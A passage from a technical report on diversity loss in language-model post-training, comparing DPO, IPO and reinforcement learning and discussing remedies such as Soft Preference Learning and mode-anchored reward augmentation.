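They also prove that the policy converges to a single limit, for any preferences and from any starting point, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\|P - \tfrac12\|_2 < 1,$$

where $P$ is the table of preference probabilities and the norm is its largest singular value after subtracting one half from every entry. Both formulas use this report's $\beta$, which is the reciprocal of theirs. The table applies them to a cycle with 75% win rates at $\beta = 0.1$.

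| α | Convergence guaranteed for λ below | Oscillation for λ above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | no value | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, neither theorem determines the result for every starting point. The practical advice is to keep a fixed reference policy, use a larger $\beta$, and take some responses from outside the current policy. The fixed reference and larger $\beta$ also limit concentration when preferences are consistent, but outside responses mainly help against cycles.

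Chen and colleagues applied the IPO update for 3,000 rounds to the four-response preference tables they built from HelpSteer. On cyclic tables, the policy fluctuated more on average as $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\beta$ rose. On strongly transitive tables, raising either one drove the final entropy close to zero. These results show that the behaviour isn't limited to the symmetric three-response cycle. But the experiments used known preferences and didn't train a language model, so they leave out shared parameters and imperfect optimisation.

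### Measured diversity after post-training

A simple measure of diversity is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model's collision probability with that of the distribution it should match. The inverse of the collision probability is an effective number of responses. In the five-response example, this number is 2.6 for the target policy, 1.2 for the in-class optimum and 3.5 for DPO. By this measure, the DPO policy is more diverse than its target even though it misses both good responses, so a diversity score needs to be read alongside a measure of quality.

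Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured diversity at each stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the responses differed in meaning. The Think and Instruct models both went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but on different data. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

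| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left after fine-tuning on reasoning traces from only two teacher models. On three mathematics and code tasks, DPO slightly increased Think's diversity. Comparing a base model with a finished one would therefore be a poor way to measure DPO's effect on diversity.

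These measurements show at which stages diversity fell, but not why. The two DPO stages differed in their starting policies and preference pairs, and nobody varied $\beta$ or the size of the policy class. A concentrated target, a restricted class or the training path could have produced the 23-point fall. Think and Instruct had no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage. If the reward there only marks answers right or wrong, every mix of correct answers has the same expected reward, so a concentrated target cannot explain narrowing among correct answers.

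Some of the lost diversity was also worth losing, because it consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated the removal of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the fall in diversity on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but only 38% on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Whether diversity fell also depends on how it is measured. In creative writing, the variety of Think's wording rose while the variety of its meaning fell by more than half.

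The same happened on a smaller scale when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user conversations with GRPO. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.193 and wording became more varied, but the average number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. Because this compares the same model before and after training, it isolates the effect of that training run, but it doesn't show how much the target policy contributed.

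Skobelev and colleagues found that three of the four instruction-tuned models they tested gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. Fine-tuning small adapters on enough human answers brought all four models' median ratios close to 1. These networks can therefore represent roughly the right amount of diversity in short survey answers, so the original shortfall is unlikely to be due to a policy class that is too small. The result is much weaker evidence about long responses, where far more combinations are possible.

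### Separating entropy from the reference policy

The KL penalty does two jobs at once, because it equals the cross-entropy between the trained and reference policies minus the trained policy's entropy. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights in a method called Soft Preference Learning. Writing $\eta$ for the weight on entropy, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \eta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

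where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy and $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the cross-entropy. Its unrestricted optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,e^{r(y)/\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta = \beta$ gives the usual target policy. For the 80% preference at $\beta = 0.1$, raising $\eta$ to 0.2 reduces the odds from a million to about 1,000, and $\eta = 1$ gives 4 to 1, in line with people's preferences. The matching pairwise loss is

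$$-\log\sigma\left(\eta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

The drawback is that the reference policy has less influence on the trained policy. At $\eta = 10\beta$, a garbled response that was $10^{20}$ times less probable than a fluent one with the same reward becomes only 100 times less probable. Slocum and colleagues accordingly found that quality fell at high settings and that intermediate ones worked best. Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole responses. Raising the sampling temperature after training also increases diversity, but it flattens each token's distribution separately, and the text soon becomes incoherent.

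In Mistral-7B models trained with each method, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of measures. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Since Soft Preference Learning works by changing the target, these results show that the target affects the diversity of real models. They don't show that a concentrated target caused all of the diversity lost under DPO, because a larger entropy weight should increase diversity whatever reduced it.

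Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards instead. It picks one good response $z$ as an anchor and gives every response $y$ above a chosen reward threshold the new reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the target policy, the second term cancels the reference probability of $y$, so all the good responses become equally likely. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave the two answers almost equally often. On user conversations, the better of two MARA versions raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.62, although semantic diversity stayed at GRPO's 0.193. Because probability is equalized over strings, an idea with many possible wordings gets a larger share than an idea with few. MARA also needs a reward for each response, which DPO's pairs do not supply.

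*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. If each update treats the divisor as fixed, it follows the gradient of $\sum_o r(o)\log p(o)$. This sum is largest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes become equally likely even without a KL penalty.

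Making the target more diverse does not help if the policy cannot represent it. In the five-response example, Soft Preference Learning with equal pair frequencies leaves the peak at $m = 3$ for every $\eta$, by the same symmetry as before. MARA has no effect here because the two good responses already have equal rewards and reference probabilities, so reinforcement learning still moves the policy to one end. Giving both good responses high probability would require a policy class that allows two peaks.
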